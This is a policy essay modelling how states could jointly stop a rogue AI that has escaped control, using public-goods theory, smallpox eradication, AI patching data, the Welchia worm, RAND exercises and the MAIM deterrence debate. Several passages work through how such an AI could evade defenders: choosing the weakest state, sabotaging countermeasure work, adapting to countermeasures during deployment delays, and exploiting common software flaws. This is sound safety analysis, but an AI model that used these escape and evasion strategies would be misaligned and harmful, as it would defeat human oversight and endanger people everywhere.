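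Besides general ability, a hunter would need skill at breaking into computers, and models have become very good at this. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose builders had reviewed its security and not planted any way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the Institute put the fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes and its computing cost at about $50.

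The conditions favoured the model. The testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave it a head start, and nobody was defending the network, whereas a rogue AI would defend the machines it had taken. The model also did not have to find and remove another AI, so the test covers only the first of the abilities that Vermeer lists, though that ability no longer looks like the obstacle.

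Chinese models are behind in this area too, but not far. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Its successor did much better, even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced its hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that on three new test networks the successor matched an Anthropic model released in June, though neither completed the hardest network.

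Over a longer period, the gap has narrowed. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

So the United States and China could build a hunter from models made at home, and any other state with enough chips could try with a downloaded one. The downloaded model might be a match for an escaped copy of an older open model, but it would be several months behind a new model from a leading American laboratory, and models improved enormously in a few months of 2026.

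When states download the same open model, their attempts also become less independent. Suppose the United States and China each have a 0.3 chance of producing a working countermeasure, and thirty other states with AI data centres have a 0.02 chance each. If all the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.73. If the thirty all use the same open model and succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.52, barely above the 0.51 that the two large states would have alone.

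A state can also borrow a frontier model. The British testers had access to an American company's best model with its safeguards off, which is roughly what a government would need to build a hunter. But this access depends on the company, and ultimately on the US government, which regulates it, so a borrowed model would not provide an independent attempt if Washington objected.

### Several AI powers against one rogue

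Some people expect a world with several AI powers to be safer for this reason. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that people would use well-behaved AI systems to stop dangerous ones. On this view, a rogue AI would be one system among many, and its opponents would have similar abilities, far more computing power, the help of the law and their own reasons to stop it. If one power misjudged the danger or lost control of its own systems, another could step in.

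Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, also want more than one country involved, but in an alliance led by the United States rather than a balance of rivals. They include loss of control over a highly capable model among the threats the alliance should prepare for. They argue that countermeasures will probably have to use advanced AI, just as vaccine research often requires handling dangerous pathogens. The work may also need data that only governments hold, such as classified intelligence and police records. A country without a leading AI company could contribute such data, so even making the countermeasure may be a joint effort.

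Sceptics reply that the attacker has advantages that do not shrink as the number of defenders grows. A rogue AI can steal money and take over computers in any country, while a defending AI has to obey the law and usually has no authority outside its own state's borders. A police force cannot raid a data centre in another country, and an army that did so might start a war.

The AI also gets to choose its method of attack. Excellent protection against hacking is of little use if the AI can do decisive harm with an engineered disease. Suppose there are four such methods, and the world is safe only if it can block all of them. If each power has an independent chance r of finding a defence against each method, and any defence protects everyone, the chance that m powers between them find all four is

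(1 − (1 − r)ᵐ)⁴

With r = 0.5, this is 0.06 for one power, 0.32 for two and 0.88 for five. On these assumptions, having several powers helps a great deal. The weak point is the assumption that any defence protects everyone. Countries can share a vaccine design, but one country's well-protected power grid doesn't protect its neighbours.

The defenders may also share a weakness. If an AI went rogue because of a training method that every laboratory used, the AI systems sent to stop it might be unreliable for the same reason. Five powers with the same fault in their systems would provide little more safety than one, and all five systems might go rogue.

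Another approach is to protect the things an AI would attack instead of trying to find the AI. A RAND paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, hypothesises that this is feasible even against an AI much cleverer than people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* is a sympathetic but doubtful reply. Human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards that RAND recommends. Keeping critical machines off the internet, for example, did not stop the Stuxnet worm. Checking and improving the defences could take years, and the things to protect range from nuclear weapons and power stations to food, water and self-driving cars.

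According to the same reply, one great attraction of the idea is that, if it worked, it would protect people from any dangerous AI, including one that a criminal or a careless developer had built from downloaded weights. No state would have to find the AI or enter a foreign network. But every country with something worth attacking would have to do the work at home.

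## What happens when defence needs both a countermeasure and its use everywhere?

When one country can design a safeguard but every country has to install it, both rules apply in turn. Designing it is a best-shot problem, since one good design is enough for everyone. Installing it is a weakest-link problem if a single gap lets the AI carry on. Varian remarked in passing that many systems mix the rules. Smallpox eradication is an unusually clear case, because almost 180 years separated the two stages.

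### Smallpox

In 1798 the English doctor Edward Jenner announced that vaccination protected people from smallpox, a disease whose more dangerous form killed nearly a third of those who caught it. He later claimed that the vaccine could wipe out the disease. Nobody had to discover vaccination again, but the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* reports that in 1959 smallpox was still endemic (constantly present) in 59 countries, which held about 60 per cent of the world's people.

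Part of the delay was technical, because a reliable vaccine that needed no cold storage became available only in the early 1950s. After that, the main problems were organisation and money. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, and the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it a year later. But WHO left the work to national governments and spent only about $0.5 million a year on it in the early 1960s. Countries reported as few as 1 case in 100, so nobody could tell where the campaign was succeeding.

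WHO's members then agreed to a more intensive campaign. Its first budget, about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, passed by only two votes, according to Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*. When the campaign began on 1 January 1967, smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries and was killing between 1.5 and 2 million people a year. A new forked needle let one vial of vaccine vaccinate four times as many people, and a villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox.

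Smallpox sometimes returned to countries that had eliminated it. Refugees from the war of independence carried it back into Bangladesh, Botswana had an epidemic, and the disease became endemic again in Iran and Iraq. Health officials called this "ping-pong smallpox", according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*. A conference in 1960 had urged countries to run their campaigns at the same time to prevent it, but Brazil and many African states would not start until WHO had dedicated money to offer them in 1967.

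By September 1973 smallpox remained in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Health workers there concentrated on searching for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone nearby. They stopped transmission in Ethiopia by the end of 1976, during a civil war, but refugees had taken the disease into Somalia. The last endemic case occurred there in October 1977. After two years of searching for more cases, WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The intensified campaign cost about $298 million, of which the endemic countries paid $200 million and international donors $98 million.

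### Why the chain held

This success is less surprising than the formula pⁿ makes it look, because the formula allows for only one attempt per country, whereas the campaign could return to a country that had failed. If each of the 31 countries had one attempt, with a 0.9 chance of clearing the disease, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only 0.04. Suppose instead that each country had a 0.5 chance of success each year and stayed clear once it had succeeded. After ten years, each country would have a 0.999 chance of being clear, and the chance that all 31 were clear would be 0.97.

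Smallpox itself also made repeated attempts at eradication possible. It infected only people, spread fairly slowly and produced a rash that almost anyone could recognise. A rogue AI could hide, and could change its methods between attempts to stop it. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, an essay from a Washington research institute, counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the smallpox campaign has succeeded.

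Barrett models eradication as a weakest-link good with a threshold in each country. A disease dies out in a country once the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. For polio R₀ is about 6, so about five people in six must be immune. The disease is eradicated worldwide only if the country with the lowest immune share reaches the threshold.

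Vaccinators can miss some people in every country and still succeed, because infected people recover or die, and an outbreak that cannot spread ends. Defenders against a rogue AI would have less margin for error, because a copy on a neglected server could keep running for as long as the hardware lasted.

### Why states joined

Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, distinguishes four situations in disease eradication. If eradication costs the world more than it is worth, no country should attempt it. If clearing the disease at home is worth the cost whatever others do, every country will do it unprompted. In the third situation, a country may find clearing the disease worthwhile only if all the others do it too. This is a coordination game, in which each country mainly needs assurance about the rest. In the fourth, the last country with the disease may gain too little from clearing it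 to make the effort worthwhile, although the world as a whole would benefit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so somebody would have to enforce an agreement, and WHO has no power to do that.

Almost every country had good reason to want smallpox eradicated. The United States had no smallpox but was spending heavily on vaccination in case a traveller brought it in. Eradication saved it about $150 million a year, which Barrett values at around $5 billion in total, 50 times the entire international cost of eradication. India gained about as much, mainly from avoided infections, at an extra cost of about $17 million. India had already tried to eliminate the disease and failed for lack of technical and managerial skill. So the weak links were mostly countries that wanted to eliminate smallpox but needed help to do it.

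Paying for their smallpox campaigns was itself a best-shot good, because one rich country could have covered the whole international cost and still gained far more than it spent. Yet in the first seven years, donors' combined cash contributions came to less than $200,000 a year. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) suggests that the United States held back partly because it hoped others would share the bill, and that no group within the country gained enough to lobby for the funding. Other countries, Sweden above all, made up the shortfall. Barrett estimates that the world's benefits were more than 400 times the costs, but concludes that the campaign "very nearly failed".

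Outside help also depends on a country having a working government. In the commentary for Resources, Barrett notes that Somalia had one in 1977 but lost it in 1991, and doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox under such conditions. The weak link can also be smaller than a country. In 2004, leaders in Kano, one of Nigeria's federal states, pulled out of a national polio vaccination day, saying the vaccine was contaminated. Polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it.

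As other countries clear a disease, the last one imports fewer cases and has less reason to act. With a rogue AI, the last country's government could have more reason to act, because an AI driven out of everywhere else might concentrate there. The exception would be a government that was profiting from the AI's presence.

### Software patches

Software security has the same two stages, with an extra one between them. Only one person needs to find a given flaw in a program. The program's maintainers, often volunteers, must then write a fix, and everyone who runs the program must install it.

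AI has made the first stage much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its strongest models to search for flaws, and it keeps a public ledger of many of the results. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger as it stood on 2 November, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). About 4 per cent of the total were therefore marked fixed.

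The figure probably makes patching look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 per cent. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the counts differ because maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, but the ledger listed only 217 of those as "fixed". Some reports also need no fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and judged that 19 described no security flaw.

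Even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no fix, and the backlog was growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in the eight weeks after 8 September, Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by 11,813, while the number marked fixed grew by 15. People could not keep up with the findings, and Anthropic says human checking limits the pace.

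These numbers don't measure the final stage, which is getting the countermeasure installed everywhere. Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be widely installed, and both Conficker and WannaCry spread through flaws that Microsoft had already patched. If a countermeasure to a rogue AI were a patch or a detection program, a laboratory could produce it in a day, but neglected machines could still lack it years later.

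### When both stages must succeed

Let r again be the chance that one state produces a working countermeasure. Suppose that the state shares it, and let p be the chance that a state which has received it manages to contain the AI at home. If all these chances are independent, the world succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) × pⁿ

The first part rises with the number of states and the second falls. If instead a countermeasure would work everywhere without anyone's help, the world fails only if nobody produces one and at least one state also fails to contain the AI by its own means. The probability of that is

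(1 − pⁿ) × (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the two cases compare as follows:

| Number of states | Both needed: chance of success | Either enough: chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.9% |
| 9 | 0.56 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 3.3% |
| 23 | 0.72 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 193 | 0.14 | almost 0% |

When defence needs both a countermeasure and its use everywhere, an intermediate number of states is best. A single state would almost certainly use a countermeasure properly but has only a 1 in 10 chance of producing one. With 193 states, at least one will almost certainly produce a countermeasure, but at least one will probably fail to use it properly. The best number is 23, which gives a 0.91 chance of finding a countermeasure and a 0.79 chance that every state uses it properly.

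A little algebra shows where the peak comes from. Adding a state to n others raises the world's chance of success only if

(1 − r)ⁿ > (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − r))

The left side is the chance that none of the existing states finds a countermeasure. With these numbers, the right side is about 0.092, so another state helps as long as the search would otherwise have more than a 9.2 per cent chance of failing. That stops being true at 23 states.

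The figure of 23 depends on the values assumed. If each state's reliability, p, rises to 0.999, the peak moves to 44 states and the chance of success there is 0.95. If p is only 0.9, the peak is at seven states and the chance of success there is just 0.25. Better research moves the peak toward fewer states. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while p stays at 0.99, the best number is six. Glasswing may be an early sign of such a change. As discovery becomes easier, extra searchers add less and failures to use what they find matter more.

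States also have less reason to search for a countermeasure when weak links may prevent it from working. In the earlier example, where each attempt cost a hundredth of the benefit, it was worthwhile for 22 states to try. But if both stages must succeed, a countermeasure is worth having only if everyone then uses it. With 193 states, the chance that everyone does so is 0.14, and once four states have decided to try, a fifth would gain too little to justify the cost of trying. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 0.34, so the world's overall chance of a successful defence falls from 0.14 to 0.05.

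### When either is enough

If a countermeasure would work by itself, the risk is highest with a moderate number of states. One state alone rarely fails to contain the AI. With nine states, the chance that at least one fails is 8.6 per cent, and the chance that none finds a countermeasure is still 39 per cent. With 50 states, the chance that at least one fails rises to 39 per cent, but the chance that none finds a countermeasure falls to 0.5 per cent. The world needs 33 states before it is as safe as it was with one.

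This recovery depends on each new state having a fair chance of finding a countermeasure. If r is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the chance of failure rises until there are 69 states, when it peaks at 25 per cent. With 193 states, it is still 12 per cent.

The type of countermeasure matters far more here than the number of states. With r = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the world fails at most 3.4 per cent of the time if a countermeasure works by itself and at least 28 per cent of the time if everyone has to use it. Most of the countermeasures considered so far seem closer to the kind everyone has to use, with the possible exception of a hunter AI that governments allowed to cross their borders.

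### States that cannot search

Both formulas treat a newcomer as one more searcher as well as one more place to contain the AI. A state with no AI laboratories adds only the place, a link without a shot. Starting from ten capable states, the effect of adding 40 others depends entirely on which kind they are:

| States | Both needed: chance of success | Either enough: chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
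| 10 capable | 0.59 | 3.3% |
| 10 capable and 40 without AI capability | 0.39 | 13.8% |
| 50 capable | 0.60 | 0.2% |

If a countermeasure works by itself, adding 40 capable newcomers makes failure much rarer, while adding 40 without AI capability makes failure four times as likely. If everyone has to use the countermeasure, the capable newcomers barely change the odds, and those without AI capability cut the chance of success by a third.

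A state without laboratories may also matter little to the weakest-link stage, because the AI may be unable to survive there. By the Oxford count, 32 countries had large data centres for AI. If the AI could survive only in those 32, and all of them can search for a countermeasure, the chance of success when both stages are needed is 0.70. If it could also survive in the other 161, the chance falls to 0.14. The states that reduce these odds most have enough chips to host the AI but too little expertise to help find a countermeasure. Countries that import AI hardware faster than they train specialists could become such states.

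### When states fail together

These figures all hold only if states succeed or fail independently. At the other extreme, suppose that all states succeed or fail together because they depend on the same software or method. The chance that all 193 states contain the AI then rises from 0.14 to 0.99, while the chance that at least one of twenty states produces a countermeasure falls from 0.88 to 0.10.

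The weakest-link rule makes one failure as bad as 193, so it is better for failures to come all at once and seldom. Under the best-shot rule one success is as good as twenty, so successes that come together are mostly wasted. Common-cause failure therefore helps a weakest-link defence and ruins a best-shot one. Where a defence has both parts, it matters which of them has the common cause. For 50 states, the chances of success are:

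| How the states' results are related | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 60% | 99.8% |
| Containment succeeds or fails together | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Countermeasures succeed or fail together | 6% | 64% |
| Each stage succeeds or fails together | 10% | 99.1% |

Reality would lie somewhere between these extremes, and partial dependence affects the two rules differently. If half of each state's 1 in 100 risk of failing to contain the AI comes from a flaw common to all, and half from its own mistakes, the chance that all 193 succeed rises only from 0.14 to 0.38, because each state can still make its own mistake. For the search, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that no known method can work, and that otherwise each state has an even chance of success. Each state's chance is still 0.1, but the world's can never exceed 0.2, however many states try.

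So it would make sense for states to search for a countermeasure by different methods and then all use the same well-tested one. The smallpox vaccination campaign was roughly like this in its second stage, although it avoided too much uniformity. Its handbook was officially a draft, so that national teams would feel free to depart from it. Its managers had learned from WHO's earlier malaria campaign, which relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT, cost more than $2 billion and failed.

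Using one tool everywhere is still risky. If it fails, it fails in every country at once, and nobody has territory free of the AI from which to recover. This makes no difference under the strict weakest-link rule, but it matters a great deal if defenders can tolerate the AI keeping a small haven.

### An AI that chooses its target

A rogue AI might be able to look for the state least able to contain it, whereas the smallpox virus could not look for the country with the weakest health service. This ability would change the odds more than the number of states does. Suppose 192 states each have a 0.999 chance of containing the AI and one has a 0.5 chance. If the AI makes a single attempt in a state picked at random, its chance of survival is 0.4 per cent. If it can narrow the choice to ten states that include the weak one, the chance is 5 per cent. If it knows which state is weakest, the chance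 is 50 per cent. Trying everywhere would raise this only to 59 per cent, and 193 attempts are much more likely to attract attention than one.

Adding reliable states makes an AI that picks its target at random less likely to choose the weak one, but doesn't protect against an AI that knows which state is weak. That knowledge would add to the advantage that Clark and Konrad found for an attacker who needs only one breakthrough.

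Varian also modelled an adversary, with the chance of a successful defence depending on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less of a burden for the defender, relative to the value it places on winning, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If effort is relatively less of a burden for the attacker, the defender has to make its greatest effort and the attacker keeps attacking. An AI whose survival depended on finding one foothold would value it very highly. A government that regarded the AI as somebody else's problem could easily value winning too little, relative to the burden of its effort, to deter the AI.

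To prevent a countermeasure by sabotage, the AI would have to disrupt every capable state's programme, so a best-shot problem for the defenders is a weakest-link problem for the AI. If it had a 90 per cent chance of ruining each programme, it would have a 73 per cent chance of stopping all of three programmes and a 12 per cent chance of stopping all of twenty. But when defence needs both a countermeasure and its use everywhere, the AI has to prevent only one of them. It could ignore the laboratories and wait in the state least likely to use what they produced.

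A rogue AI would also gain from any delay between developing a countermeasure and using it everywhere. If the AI had a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a way round the countermeasure, a tool that took ten months to reach the last state would have a 60 per cent chance of still working when it arrived. The officials who wanted simultaneous smallpox campaigns were worried about reinfection. Every state would have a stronger reason to act at the same time against an AI that could study a countermeasure in one country and prepare for it in the next.

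Finally, the AI could look for a common cause of failure instead of waiting for one to occur. The flaws that Anthropic lists include some in the Linux operating system and in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, and organisations in practically every country run both. If a rogue AI found such a flaw before the defenders did, it could enter machines in every state at once. Suppose this raised the risk of a common failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. The chance that the defence held in all 193 states would be 0.5, still better than the 0.14 if each state had an independent 1 in 100 risk. But independent failures would leave the AI running in about two states on average, while a common failure would leave it running in all 193.

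## When does it add danger that more states can strike?

The best-shot argument assumes that one state's attempt to stop a rogue AI won't do more harm than good, and its formula includes only the attempts that help. But a state that can act for the whole world can also do so by mistake. For example, it might detonate nuclear weapons in space to stop an AI that its developer could have switched off.

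Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such mistakes become more likely as more parties gain the power to act, even if all of them want what is best for everyone. In one of their examples, any of twenty technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen consider the idea and reject it. The twentieth, which has the most favourable estimate, thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, in effect deciding for all the others. The Earth’s average temperature falls by almost 1°C.

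### How the curse works

Let V be the true value of an action to the world, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. None of the n states knows V. Each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. If F(d) is the probability that the error is no greater than d, then the chance that a given state acts when it should not is

u = 1 − F(−V)

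If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one state acts wrongly is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

This is the best-shot formula with u in place of r. For example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One state would act wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With four states, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

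Each of these states is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it, so the average of many estimates would be close to the truth. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. With ten states it is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high, and with twenty it is 1.9. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much.

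If the action is worthwhile, overcautious states do little harm, since another state will probably act. The problem is reversed when an action needs everyone, because any party can then block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution. If containment has to succeed in every state, one government that wrongly thinks the danger is exaggerated can block it in the same way.

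The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be an example of the curse. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and so started Britain's own bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was a mistake, but it shows how one person's estimate of a danger can commit many others to a course of action.

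### Mistaken strikes and successful ones

Suppose that in a false alarm each state has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding on a drastic strike. The chance that at least one does so is 2 per cent with two states, 8.6 per cent with nine (the number that have nuclear weapons) and 18 per cent with twenty. The risk recurs with every false alarm, so if nine states faced ten of them, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be 60 per cent.

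More states also bring more chances of success when the danger is real. With r = 0.1 as before, the two effects compare as follows:

| Number of states | Real rogue AI: at least one working countermeasure | False alarm: at least one mistaken strike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 2 | 19% | 2% | 17 points |
| 9 | 61% | 8.6% | 53 points |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 70 points |
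| 25 | 93% | 22% | 71 points |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 60 points |
| 193 | almost 100% | 86% | 14 points |

If real and false alarms are equally common, and a mistaken strike does as much harm as a successful countermeasure does good, the difference in the last column measures how well off the world is. It is largest with 25 states. At that point a countermeasure is already very likely, so more states mostly raise the chance of a mistaken strike.

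For other values, let a be the chance that an alarm is real, B the benefit of a successful countermeasure and H the harm of a mistaken strike. Adding a state to n others helps on balance only if

aB × r(1 − r)ⁿ > (1 − a)H × u(1 − u)ⁿ

The left side is the expected gain from a newcomer that succeeds where all the others would have failed. The right side is the expected loss from a newcomer that strikes wrongly when all the others would have held back. Both shrink as n grows, but the left side shrinks faster if r is greater than u. In that case the expected loss eventually exceeds the expected gain, even if the gain is larger at first.

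The turning point depends heavily on how common false alarms are and how much harm a mistaken strike does. If nine alarms in ten are false, the best number of states falls from 25 to two. If alarms are real half the time but a mistaken strike does only a tenth as much harm, the best number rises to 49. A countermeasure that does no harm when used on a false alarm, such as a well-tested software patch, has no turning point, so adding states always helps.

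The calculation also assumes that states make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same false report, the chance of a mistaken strike could stay close to 1 per cent no matter how many states there were, but several might strike at once.

### The Welchia worm

On 11 August 2003, the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows, and it infected more than 100,000 computers within a week. Later that month, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, across the whole internet as a countermeasure, without asking anyone. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw and tried to remove Blaster and install the patch that Microsoft had released in July.

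Welchia itself did a good deal of damage. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that it brought web services on 50,000 US Navy computers almost to a standstill by saturating the network with traffic. The Navy had not needed Welchia's help against Blaster, because its antivirus software already recognised Blaster and had kept it out, but the software could not yet recognise Welchia. Staff were about to install Microsoft's patch, and had delayed only to test it thoroughly because earlier patches had caused problems.

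Kaspersky's *U.S. State Department Blames the Welchia Virus* describes a later computer failure that left thousands of visa applicants waiting. American officials did not publicly name the program responsible, but staff had found Welchia at one facility, according to a message to embassies. Blaster was still infecting computers a year later.

Weaver (2003) wrote in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea that defensive worms of this kind could protect the internet. Welchia is only a small precedent, since it was crude and its author may never have tested it on a large network. But it clogged networks by accident, whereas Vermeer's "digital vermin" would use up computing power on purpose, including in countries that were managing well without them.

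### An attack with no known author

A government may also be right that something terrible is happening but wrong about who is responsible. Smith and colleagues examined this problem in Robot Insurgency, a set of four RAND exercises with a mock US National Security Council, each lasting about two hours. They ran the exercises over two months from spring 2025 and reported the results that October.

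Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, but only one person in the third had.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is behind them. By the second turn, a week later, the government has confirmed that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

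In all four exercises, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from acting in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

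The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely against an AI. A wrong guess would therefore waste time and could turn the most useful partner into an enemy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that competition over AI would in any case make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

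Cooperation also requires both governments to guess correctly who attacked. Suppose that after an attack by a rogue AI, the United States and China each have an independent 20 per cent chance of blaming the other. The chance that neither blames the other is 64 per cent. If five powers had to cooperate, and each had the same independent chance of blaming one of the others, the chance that none did would be 33 per cent.

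Waiting for better evidence would reduce this risk, but the players also feared further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive measures. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible and that don't require striking another country, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

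Once they knew the attacker was an AI, players in every exercise wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an AI that had spread so far might be almost impossible to stop. They asked for faster ways to trace an attack to its source, a response plan made in advance, and a back channel to China that the two governments would set up before any crisis.

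These exercises show what some well-informed Americans thought they would do. Four runs are too few to show how often a real government would blame the wrong party. All the players advised the same government, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would interpret the attack or an American mobilisation. The second turn also gave the players a certainty they might never have in reality, because a capable AI could leave evidence that pointed to a state.

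### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want to use the power to strike as a way to prevent a disaster. In March 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

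The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. A state that built it and kept control might be able to dominate all the others, and if that state lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. They could first disrupt a model's training in secret, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres physically. A state that expects sabotage may decide not to start the project.

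Under MAIM, one capable saboteur is enough to stop a dangerous project, so prevention becomes a best-shot good. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because a single state that mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one can start a conflict by sabotaging it.

Detection is one of the main difficulties. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals. The opposite mistake is just as possible. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that China was racing towards superintelligence, and attack. Each side would know that the other might make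 this mistake, and so would have a reason to attack first.

Even quite good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in twenty large AI projects is a dangerous attempt at superintelligence, and an intelligence agency raises the alarm over 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be false.

States would also have trouble deciding when to strike. Hendrycks suggests that they should treat fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AIs design their own successors, as a reason for sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this would leave very little time to react. AI already does part of the research, and its share could grow in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. States could see more if they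 inspected each other's data centres, but Abecassis finds the argument for this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win them the right to inspect, yet they could not tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

Sabotage might also do too little damage to deter anyone. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an attack they could go back to the last good copy. Even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that a state is about as badly off if it gives up a project as if it loses the project to sabotage, so it may as well risk continuing.

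Finally, an attack on a data centre could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that an American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and then their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous, and that both attitudes would have to change before MAIM could work.

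In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say MAIM would reduce the danger by having states discuss their limits, give warnings and begin with mild sabotage. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also deny that MAIM needs the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, such as being able to identify an attacker and retaliate, because states would sabotage a project to stop it.

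They also think that limits need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested this by taking down its power grid. If a state ignored the early warnings and protected its project against attack, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

The reply is convincing about where the danger comes from. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A nuclear power can wait safely as long as it can still retaliate. Waiting offers no such safety in this race, because a state that waits is dominated if the leader succeeds and shares in the ruin if the leader loses control of its AI.

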